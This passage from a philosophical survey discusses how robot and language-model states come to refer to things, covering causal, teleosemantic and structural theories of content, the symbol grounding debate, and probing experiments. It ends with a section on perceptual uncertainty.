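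In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske added a learning period. During training, a teacher makes sure that only mugs switch R on. This fixes R's content as "mug", so any candle that switches R on later causes an error. Fodor objected that learning has no principled end point. That is a good objection for children, who keep adjusting their use of a word for years, but a weak one for many robots, because engineers stop training a network on a definite date and freeze its weights.

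*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Fodor's other objection, which applies fully to robots. If the teacher had shown the robot a candle on the last day of training, R would have switched on. So the robot may have learned "mug or candle" all along, and nothing in its training would reveal this. If we appeal to the teacher's intention that it learn "mug", the content again comes from the teacher.

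Fodor proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Foxes make us think "dog" only because dogs do, and dogs would still have this effect if foxes didn't. In the kitchen example, this would mean that candles switch R on only because mugs do. It is unclear why that would be true of a robot, since R responds to certain shapes and colours. If every mug turned green, red candles would still switch R on. The proposal also faces the distance problem. Repainting the mugs breaks the link from mugs to R but not the link from pixels to R, while breaking the pixel link breaks both. If everything that switches R on does so through a single pixel pattern, that pattern is the fundamental cause on Fodor's test.

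### What a state is for

A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Which one it is depends on its function. Teleosemantic theories explain content through functions, and most of them define functions by history. Roughly, on Karen Neander's definition, the function of a body part is whatever parts of that type did in an animal's ancestors that caused natural selection to favour them. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Similarly, a state can have the function of responding to mugs and still respond to a candle, so these theories allow for error.

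In 1986 Dretske used functions to explain what a state represents, but he saw a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north. In their part of the world, this leads them down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is just to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

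Dretske argued that determinate content requires a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If a robot recognised mugs by sight and then learned to recognise them by touch and by the clink of china, there would be no fixed list of sensory signals that its inner state could stand for instead of mugs. Critics reply that, on this account, senses that work from birth could not represent distant objects. The account would also exclude a robot that has only a camera and can no longer learn.

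Ruth Millikan looks at how a state is used after it occurs. In her theory, a producer passes a representation to a consumer, and the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why it survived. When a frog's eye sends a signal, its tongue shoots out. Ancestral frogs benefited when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal means "frog food here". In the robot, the vision software produces R and the arm consumes it. If the designers kept this arrangement through many versions because the arm fetched mugs, R means "mug". This also deals with the distance problem, because the arm needed an actual mug to succeed, and a pattern of pixels alone was not enough.

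Neander objected that this makes the content too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow standing nearby, so the signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the eye can't have the function of producing such a signal, because it doesn't pick up signs of infection or crows. Neander's theory emphasizes what the producer responds to, so it implies that the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving.

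The philosopher Ken Aizawa makes a similar point in the discussion of Gualtiero's post. Snapping at moving dots gets the frog flies often enough to be worthwhile, so selection could explain the behaviour just as well if the eye represented dots rather than flies. Similarly, the robot's R could represent "red cylinder" rather than "mug". A candle is a red cylinder, so on that reading R was correct and the arm's strategy failed.

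Shea's theory combines task functions with correlations. Task functions are outcomes that a system produces from a variety of starting points and despite disturbances. The system's history must also explain why it produces the outcome, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback or, for organisms, the outcome's contribution to staying alive. The inner state R then stands for the condition whose correlation with R most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

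Suppose the robot learned by trial and error, and a person pressed a reward button each time it handed over a mug. Handing over mugs is then a task function. R helps the robot do this because R correlates with a mug being where the arm reaches. R correlates even more closely with pixels, but that correlation explains the robot's success only because the pixels correlate with the mug. So R stands for the mug, and it misrepresents when a candle switches it on.

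What R stands for depends on where the reward comes from. If a program had given a reward whenever the gripper held something red, handing over red things would explain what the robot learned, and on Shea's account R would stand for red things, whatever the engineers intended. Shea also lets deliberate design create a task function. His example is a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, which no feedback could have reinforced. But he does not treat design as a source of original content, because it relies on the designer's thoughts. The hand-programmed kitchen robot therefore has only borrowed content, while a robot that learned from feedback could have some original content.

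Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. He thinks the frog's signal is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and sees no reason to expect anything more precise from such a simple system. R may likewise be indeterminate between "mug" and "thing to drink from". But if the robot has a separate state for glasses, "thing to drink from" fits less well, because it would not explain why the two states lead to different movements.

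On a historical theory, an inner state can also be about something the system cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which like the sight of red and climb hills to see it. Their predators, the snorfs, stay in the valleys, so the kimus that climb survive. On Millikan's theory, the kimus' inner state is about the absence of snorfs, though no living kimu has ever met one. Pietroski takes this as a refutation of the theory. Shea accepts the conclusion for simple enough creatures, and says we resist it because we picture the kimus consciously experiencing red. He may be right about that, but the case shows that the content a historical theory assigns can be very different from what the system responds to.

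### Structural resemblance

A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. The kitchen robot could represent its surroundings in a similar way if it had three states for the mug, the bowl and the kettle, with relations among them that match the objects' positions on the counter. In Shea's definition, a relation V on inner states corresponds to a relation H in the world if some function *f* pairs the states with objects so that, for every two states,

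V(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds if and only if H(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)) holds.

This requirement is far too easy to satisfy. We can pair the three states with the three objects in any way and choose any relation among the objects, such as "heavier than" or "bought before". We can then define V to hold between two states exactly when the chosen relation holds between their objects. A correspondence therefore always exists, and the same three states match the objects' positions, weights and dates of purchase, as well as any other three things in the world.

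Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system uses it. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so a relation among the calls matches height. But the monkeys don't use that relation, so the calls are not about height.

In rats, a relation between inner states appears to guide behaviour. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before the rat sets off, these cells fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan, and a rat that picks the shorter sequence also gets the shorter route. The links between the cells therefore stand for nearness between places.

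Structure alone doesn't determine which places a map represents. A second kitchen or a doll's house with the same layout would match the robot's map equally well. The rat's cells are about this arena because they also respond to where the rat is now. So the resemblance can explain how a map represents distances, but the map needs a causal link to represent a particular place.

### The same robot on Twin Earth

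In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and kettles is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Someone on Earth who knows no chemistry has a twin there who is the same on the inside, and both call the liquid "water". Putnam argued that the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If he is right, nothing inside the two speakers determines by itself what the word refers to. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives Putnam's slogan for this, that contents "ain't in the head", and calls the general view semantic externalism.

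Two robots with identical hardware and software could be sent to two kitchens that look the same, and their memories could, by chance, stay identical bit for bit. If each robot creates the symbol `mug-1`, one symbol refers to the mug in the first kitchen and the other to the mug in the second. An engineer with complete memory dumps from both robots couldn't tell which mug either symbol refers to without knowing which kitchen the robot was in.

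Causal and historical theories can explain this, because different mugs caused the two symbols, but resemblance can't, since each robot's map fits both kitchens. The implications of externalism are less clear for general terms. Suppose a robot learns to recognise water on Earth and its owner then moves it to Twin Earth. Historical theories imply that its water state still stands for H₂O, so it misrepresents the contents of every kettle there. If current correlations fix the content, the state gradually comes to stand for XYZ. Engineers often train a robot in one place and use it in another, so the difference between these theories could matter when they judge whether a deployed robot is making errors.

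*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) applies externalism to an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant a score of 550. None of the network's roughly 150,000 connections shows why that number measures creditworthiness. With different training data, the same initial network could have ended up estimating political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever argue that the explanation has to come from outside the network, but that existing externalist theories rely too heavily on human features and need adapting. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses causal and historical theories to argue that some language models also meet the conditions for reference.

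A common objection to historical theories concerns accidental duplicates. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained kitchen robot, the result would fetch mugs just as well, yet on these theories its version of R would at first stand for nothing. That is hard to accept if content is supposed to explain behaviour, since the behaviour is the same. Defenders can answer that content explains why the behaviour succeeds and how the system came to have it, and that the random system came to have it by luck. Ordinary copies raise less of a problem, because a manufacturer copies the weights of a robot that worked.

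### "That mug"

So far R has mostly been about a kind of thing. But the robot has to pick up one particular mug, and a description is a poor way to single out a particular object. "The red mug" fits both of two identical red mugs on the counter, and if someone paints the intended mug blue, the description no longer fits it.

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), argued that perception allows a different kind of thought, which we express with words such as "that mug". A person who looks at a mug receives a continuing stream of information from it, can keep track of it and knows where it is in relation to their own body. According to Evans, this is how the person knows which object the thought is about, even if they are wrong about its colour or wrong that it is a mug. He held that thinking about an object requires knowing which object it is, so someone who once saw two indistinguishable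 steel balls, and now remembers nothing that tells them apart, can't think about just one of them. He also concluded that someone who hallucinates a mug has no thought of this kind, because there is no object for it to be about.

Evans's conditions leave the mechanism largely unspecified. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, proposes one for human vision. He argues that the visual system has a small number of indexes, each of which attaches to an individual object and stays with it as it moves or changes. An index works like the word "that". The system can then use it to check the object's colour, look at the object more closely or point to it.

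Pylyshyn's main argument is that, for some judgements, the visual system must pick out individual objects before it identifies their properties. To see that six dots lie in a straight line, it has to register which dots it is comparing while ignoring what each looks like. Experiments with moving objects support this. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs briefly showed a letter in a box that then moved. The letter's effect on later responses moved with the box rather than staying at the old location. People can also track four or five moving objects at once, which is roughly the number of indexes that *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)* posits.

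Indexes would also stop the regress in Harnad's dictionary. If we could pick things out only by description, each concept would lead to further concepts, but an index connects to an object without describing it. Roboticists have used related ideas. Pylyshyn cites Lespérance and Levesque, who argued that robots need to represent things relative to themselves, as in "the object in line with the direction I am heading". The later problem of keeping a robot's symbol attached to the same object is a practical version of the problem indexes address.

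An index does not solve the distance problem, though. It attaches to a cluster of features in the visual image, and such a cluster usually, but not always, comes from a single object. When the dishcloth hangs behind the mug, one cluster comes from both. We still need a reason to say that the index refers to something on the counter and not to the cluster, and the best candidate is the index's purpose, which is to guide the hand. An index also can't be mistaken on its own. Pylyshyn writes that a purely causal connection "has no room for misperception", since we misperceive a thing only when we take it for something it is not. The robot makes the error when it attaches `mug` to an indexed candle. So an index can help determine which object a state is about, but the content "mug" has to come from elsewhere.

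Indexes may help a little with Quine's problem, as the neuroscientist Eric Thomson suggests in the discussion of Gualtiero's post. Josh Weisberg objects there that vision doesn't seem fine-grained enough to distinguish a rabbit from a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Thomson replies by proposing to show people films in which a rabbit's parts come together and pull apart. If the visual system used one index for the joined parts and several for the separate ones, that would be evidence that it treats the rabbit as one thing. Weisberg's objection still seems logically right, but an experiment could rule out some readings that matter in practice, for example when we ask whether a robot treats a mug and its lid as one object. Pylyshyn later argued with Fodor that a science of the mind must rely on causal reference alone and give up richer notions of meaning, according to the review of *Minds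 without Meanings* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

### Does perception depict anything?

All of these theories assume that perceptual states are about things in the world. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* (2026), rejects the idea that the brain builds an inner model of its surroundings. Coal in daylight sends more light to the eye than white paper indoors, but we still see the coal as black and the paper as white. The usual explanation is that the brain infers the properties of the surfaces. Barenholtz thinks this step is unnecessary, because if the signals contain enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use them directly to control behaviour. A door's apparent distance would then be a cue for how to move through it, not a picture of where it is. Barenholtz compares this to a language model, which produces one word at a time and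 feeds each back in to produce the next.

Researchers have found states inside artificial networks that seem to contradict this. A network that learned only from sequences of moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board, and simple decoders can read the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of language models. Barenholtz thinks it is a mistake to infer a world model from such findings, whether in machines or in brains. He has a point, because the findings are correlations, and correlation alone isn't enough for content. But if an experimenter changes the encoded board and the network's moves change to suit the new position, then the network uses the correlation.

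Guiding action and representing the world are also less opposed than Barenholtz suggests. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, R has content *because* it guides the arm. Millikan calls states that describe and direct at once pushmi-pullyu representations, and R could be one of these, with a content such as "mug here, grasp it". Barenholtz's view does make it doubtful that R must represent the mug as a mug. If the robot only ever picks things up, "graspable thing here" explains its success about as well as "mug here" does.

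The view is less convincing when the object is out of sight. The rat's cells run through a route before the rat takes a step, when its senses can't yet supply signals from the places along the way. Barenholtz could describe this as another sequence in which each state produces the next, but the shorter sequence leads to the shorter path only because the links between the cells match distances in the arena, as they must in a map. A robot that plans a trip to a mug in a closed cupboard needs something similar, since it has no light from the mug to guide its arm.

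## Can a system refer to things it has never perceived?

A robot that plans a trip to a closed cupboard for a mug has at least seen mugs before. But many vision-language-action models start out as language models, which learned from text before anyone connected them to a camera or an arm. If the word "mug" refers to nothing in such a model, the robot's later training has to establish the reference, whereas that training has less to add if the word already refers to mugs.

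An older version of the question is whether thought needs the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces it from Aristotle, who held that the soul "never thinks without an image", through Aquinas and Hume. Reference is a narrower issue, because an inner state might be about mugs even in a system that doesn't think.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a system can't learn to refer to things from text alone. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It may send the signals for "coconut" at all the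 right moments, but it has never come across a coconut and probably doesn't realise that the signals stand for anything.

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to form, and so does a network that learns from text.

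Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be exposed when a castaway asked about concrete things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now handle such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect. No test of its replies could refute this version, but it also has less support because, without the prediction, the argument depends on our intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own.

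One response is that the octopus inherits meaning from the castaways. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two arguments of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in a model's training text have histories of use that link them to things, so the text is more than bare strings. Koch applies this to names, arguing that people today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers has passed the name down to them, and that a model joins the chain by learning from their texts. This explains how the words a model prints can refer, but it doesn't show that the model itself refers. A photocopy of "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" also refers to Napoleon, and nobody would credit the photocopier with reference. To find out whether the model differs from a photocopier, we have to consider its inner states.

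### Five kinds of grounding

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then estimates how probable each possible next token is. During training, an algorithm compares these estimates with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

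Coelho Mollo and Millière's vector grounding problem is whether any of these vectors are about something outside language. Vectors seem to have the same problem as the symbols in Harnad's dictionary, since each vector reflects only how a token relates to other tokens. Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish before attempting an answer.

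| Kind of grounding | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Mug" and mugs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and inner representations of sensing and moving | "Mug" and a stored image of a mug, or the movement of gripping a handle |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Mug", "cup" and "handle" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Two people agree on whether a beer glass with a handle is a "mug" |
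| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Mug" and its entry in a product database |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, and indefinitely many networks of words are coherent, so coherence alone can't determine which one fits our world. Linking a word to a database entry doesn't help, because the entry is another representation that needs a link to the world. Two speakers can align their meanings only if their thoughts or words already mean something. Sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad proposed in 1990, links a word such as "mug" to an inner image, but doesn't explain what makes the image about mugs. They allow one exception, for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inferences.

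Harnad did not think this described his view. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he wrote that a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and manipulate its referents in the world. For the word "mug", that ability involves actual mugs, not just images of them. The elimination argument therefore shows that inner images aren't enough, but not that a system can do without senses and limbs.

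### The sensorigraph

The 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper contains a thought experiment about this question. In the distant future, millions of people receive a brain implant at birth. The implant, called the sensorigraph, records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network, the S-model, on the recordings. It divides each recording into chunks of about five seconds, compresses the earlier chunks into a vector and predicts the next chunk. Eventually it can continue any recording with sights, sounds and movements that nobody could tell from a real person's.

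The S-model has as much sensorimotor grounding as a system could have. It links "mug" to the look of a mug, its weight and the movements of an arm that lifts it. But like a language model, it has only ever predicted the next item in sequences that people produced, and has never interacted with a mug. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee reference, and that a language model's lack of it doesn't rule reference out. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and expect that the S-model would speak more convincingly than a language model, but they consider this a difference of degree.

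The example is less effective against Harnad, because the S-model never does anything. Suppose an engineer connected it to a robot so that the movements it predicted drove a real arm. The arm might pick up a mug on the first attempt. By Harnad's 2023 definition, the model's word "mug" would then be at least a good candidate for direct grounding. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the new connection would change nothing by itself, because no further training had taken place. They therefore disagree with Harnad about whether reference depends on what a system can do now or on how its inner states came about.

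### How text could be enough

In their positive argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the causal and historical theories of content to language models. In their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about mugs because mugs exist, and the patterns in their writing reflect how mugs behave. Even word order can carry information, since the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. The model is connected to mugs through other people, but so are humans to many of the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

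The second condition is harder to meet, because training to predict the next token seems to reward only success with language. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage, in which developers fine-tune the model to give better answers. If judges always prefer the more accurate of two answers, and an algorithm then makes the preferred answers more probable, some inner states will survive because they track the facts. These states can then misrepresent, since a false answer fails the standard of accuracy that shaped them. The model needn't be very accurate, because a state can have the function of tracking something even if it often fails to.

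They argue more tentatively that text prediction can be enough on its own in some domains. The same situation can be described in many different ways, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising the descriptions.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are impressive without it, so it would be odd if it determined whether they could refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and reference are separate matters, since many simple animals have inner states that are about things. This is a good reply, but their view has a strange consequence, which they accept. As with the accidental copy of the kitchen robot, if text prediction alone happened to produce the same weights as fine-tuning, some states would refer in one network but not in the other.

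Cojocariu's more serious objection concerns who does the selecting. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a language model that gives a false answer loses a reward only if a human rater notices, so its training history is connected to the world through the raters. If the raters all believe that a toxic glaze is safe for mugs, training will favour answers that agree with them. The kitchen robot's inner state stood for red things when a program rewarded it for red things, whatever the engineers intended. By the same reasoning, some of the language model's states might stand for what raters find convincing rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore strongest where raters check answers against the facts, or where the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs.

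Cojocariu also offers a different account of grounding, in which organisms achieve it through encounters that matter to them. A child forms a connection with cats before learning the word "cat", and the word then attaches to that connection. On this account, no test that uses only language could distinguish grounding from great skill with words. But because the account makes grounding a matter of experience, it does not address what an inner state is about.

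### What a body adds

If training on text can be enough for a system to refer to things, then reference requires neither a body nor several senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having these is not sufficient either, and discuss several existing systems to show why.

CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It connects words to images, but its training rewarded only correct matches, so it is doubtful that the training favoured states that track the things in the pictures. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. If the robot drops a mug, nobody uses the failure to retrain the language model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to.

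Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because training on robot movements changes the network itself. This training can preserve some of the network's states because they help the arm achieve something. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems of this kind, including Google's Gemini Robotics, as among the most interesting cases to appear since the first version of their paper.

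The verdict on SayCan is convincing, but the one on CLIP is harder to defend. A caption usually fits a photograph because of what was in front of the camera, so a network that has to match millions of captions to photographs could save capacity by tracking the objects photographed. A language model could save capacity in the same way, by tracking the situations people write about, and if that argument works for text, it should work for captioned pictures too.

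How much a robot gains from its training also depends on what the training rewards. If it learns by copying recorded movements, it is judged directly on how well it matches a recording, as the S-model is. The mug matters only indirectly, because people chose recordings in which someone managed to lift it. A robot that learns from its own spills has a more direct connection to the mug.

### Borrowed grounding

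Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. Both start from a person's situation *h*, which covers what they already know and want to find out. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a language model and interprets the string of tokens it produces.

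Both routes lead to a set of propositions, and each proposition is itself a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Everything the person takes from the model's answer must be something that an ideally careful reader could have learned from the texts. Floridi and colleagues call any proposition that fails this test a hallucination. Suppose reliable sources list a mug's capacity as 300 millilitres and the model answers 350. That answer is a hallucination even if all the sources contain the same misprint and the mug does hold 350.

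People in different situations can also write the same prompt. If the owners of two different mugs both ask, "How much does my mug hold?", the model is safe only if it sticks to propositions that belong to both owners' sets:

⋂ P_human(*h*′), taken over every situation *h*′ that leads to this prompt

Floridi and colleagues represent experience as a direct arrow from a person's situation to the world. They argue that language models lack this direct access and use content that people have already grounded. They conclude that the models circumvent the symbol grounding problem and that hallucination is built into how the models work.

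The scheme clearly defines hallucination, but it can't establish the conclusion about grounding. It defines the user as the one who interprets the model's output, so it already assumes that the output needs a reader to give it meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that language models lack direct access to the world, but argue that reference doesn't require it. The arrow for experience also doesn't explain how people refer to Napoleon, since nobody alive has perceived him.

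Harnad explains that people can refer to Napoleon without ever having perceived him because they can learn new words from definitions. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes", for example, can learn "zebra" without seeing one. His work with colleagues on the structure of dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define all the others. Someone blind from birth can learn about colours from sighted people because they have grounded enough other words through their own experience.

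Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, concludes that a language model can't ground words indirectly because it has no directly grounded words to start from. He considers "circumvent" too generous a term for what the models do and calls it cheating, with the writings of grounded people as their "crib notes". He also finds the arrow for experience too weak, because grounding requires being able to do things with a word's referents as well as receive signals from them. His standard is a robot whose words and actions nobody could distinguish from a human's over a full range of tasks.

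Harnad points out that the words in a definition need to be grounded only for the learner, not for the source. People can learn new words from a dictionary even though a dictionary has no understanding. So a robot that had learned its first thousand or so words by handling things could learn most of a language from an ungrounded language model.

Harnad requires the direct links to be in the same system as the indirect ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, though they admit that the models' complete dependence on people is "a substantial difference from the biological case". Harnad's requirement is reasonable if we want to know how a learner could come to understand a word, since definitions alone would only lead the learner to more words. It is harder to justify as a condition on reference. If history determines what a state is about, a system can have a state about mugs even if it couldn't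 recognise one.

### Referential profiles

Rhee, a physicist, thinks this debate treats reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can inspect another person's private link between "Paris" and Paris. We conclude that someone is referring to the French capital because they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and keep to the same city throughout a conversation. Rhee calls the structure underlying these abilities a referential profile. It includes the descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and social uses that together let a speaker settle on one thing.

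A system can have some parts of a profile without the others. A person's profile for "mug" might include the feel of a warm handle and the memory of a burnt tongue. A language model has neither, but it can have descriptions of mugs, inferences about them and the contrast with "bowl". Rhee explains how these get into the network. People's dealings with mugs shape their language, the language shapes the training data, and training turns regularities in the data into numerical relations that affect what the model does. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative form of reference but lack the human form.

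Profiles fill a gap in the inheritance arguments. A chain of use that leads back to Paris doesn't explain how a model keeps the French city apart from the Texan one halfway through a conversation, and a profile might. But a profile probably can't fix what a word refers to. If the octopus's replies are as good as the story claims, it has an excellent profile for "coconut". An octopus on Twin Earth could have the same profile for a different fruit, and only the history of the messages would distinguish what the two octopuses mean by the word. Rhee accepts that this history matters, so profiles are best understood as explaining how a system *uses* reference that it gets from elsewhere.

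### What networks recover from text

Experiments can show how much of the perceived world a network recovers from text. The first ones, now mainly of historical interest, looked for the structure of space and colour. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues tried to use the internal states of several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries shared a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones.

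A year later, Patel and Pavlick drew simple grids in text characters and gave language models a few examples of positions labelled with words such as "left" or "north". They also showed the models colour words paired with the three numbers that specify each colour on a screen, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. They then tested the models on new grids and colours. GPT-3, the largest model, did well on both tasks and even handled rotated grids, while the smaller models could not generalise across grids in this way. In 2023, Li and colleagues compared 12 language models that had learned only from text with 14 networks that had learned only from images. A simple linear mapping could translate between the two kinds of network, and the match was better for larger networks.

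A more recent paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compares models' concepts with people's for about 4,442 words. It uses two collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and one from 3,500, which cover 18 dimensions. Seven are general, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six are about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five are about actions with particular parts of the body, such as the torso.

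Xu and colleagues gave matching instructions to four models and ran each four times. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. On most of the general dimensions, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and actions.

Average ratings can hide differences between individuals, so the researchers also compared each model run with each person's ratings, and used agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

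| Model | Learned from | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Another analysis compared whole patterns of similarity, such as whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two GPT models, agreement with people was 0.13 standard deviations lower for the senses than for the general dimensions, and 1.87 lower for actions. For the two Google models, it was more than two standard deviations lower for both the senses and actions.

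Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training agreed more closely with people on visual dimensions, and on some related ones such as touch. This suggests that images add something that text lacks. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of images. Gemini had also learned from images, yet it didn't reach the human benchmark on any sensory dimension. All four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

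These ratings are also weaker evidence about reference than they might seem, because they measure how well a model can report what people experience. Someone born without a sense of smell might give unusual ratings for "flower" and still talk about flowers. A model whose ratings match people's perfectly might just have learned from text how people describe flowers.

### Why a matching structure is not enough

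The studies of space and colour show that text preserves many of the relations among the things people write about. A network can learn from text that orange is more similar to red than green is, without having seen any of them. So the octopus could learn a good deal about the structure of the islands from the messages alone.

This still doesn't show that the network's states refer to colours or cities. As with the map of the kitchen, some correspondence between two sets of items is always easy to find, and the same structure can fit more than one place. The researchers also provide part of the link themselves when they fit a decoder to cities whose positions they know, so that they can read other cities' coordinates from the network. Without those examples, a pattern of distances would not determine which end was north. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that a structural match can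 contribute to reference only when combined with the right causes and history.

Nanda and colleagues provided better evidence in 2023 by intervening on the network that had learned Othello. Its internal activity encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and when they changed the code for a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as evidence that training gave these states the function of tracking the board.

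Researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in general language models. Rhee cites features that respond to particular entities, neurons that store particular facts, and patterns of activity related to emotions. Rhee considers these findings important but indirect evidence for referential profiles.

Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed and a list of moves completely determines the position. The same lists could come from a game on a wooden board or from a computer program with no physical board. The network's states would be identical in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether they are about physical discs and squares or only about the abstract state of a game.

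Ordinary text has no such fixed rules or list of objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if language models represent the world, they may divide it differently from people. A network's closest equivalent to "mug" might include other things because grouping them with mugs helped it predict text. A robot built on that network could then reach for one of those things when someone asks for a mug, unless later training corrects the difference.

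## What does perception leave uncertain, and can a machine itself be uncertain?

Even if the robot's training has gone well and its word "mug" refers to mugs, it still has to find one when its owner asks. Its camera shows only the near side of objects, and not always clearly.

### Four kinds of doubt

Sensor noise is the easiest kind of uncertainty to deal with. In dim light, the same pixel may read 117 in one frame and 124 in the next, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed. Averaging a few frames removes most of the noise.

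Averaging doesn't help if two different situations produce the same image, like the full and empty mugs seen from a low angle. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAConf* that a robot arm in trouble can look much the same on camera as one working normally, so their system also reads the arm's state, such as how far the gripper is open.

A robot can also see an object clearly and not know which category applies. A wide cup without a handle could be a mug or a bowl, and a sharper image won't settle that, because the doubt is about where the category ends. (Whether it is the same cup as yesterday is a separate question, about identity.)

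Finally, the truth may be missing from the robot's model. If the model lists the counter, the dishwasher and the cupboard as places for a mug, and someone has left the mug in the garden, the robot has no probability for the garden at all, so it isn't unsure about it.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Statisticians more often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance (*alea* is Latin for dice), and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to robots that learn from demonstrations. If some people lift mugs by the handle and others by the rim, the robot can't know which grip the next person would use, however many demonstrations it sees, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the robot has seen hardly any demonstrations with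 glass mugs, its uncertainty about them is epistemic, and more demonstrations would reduce it.

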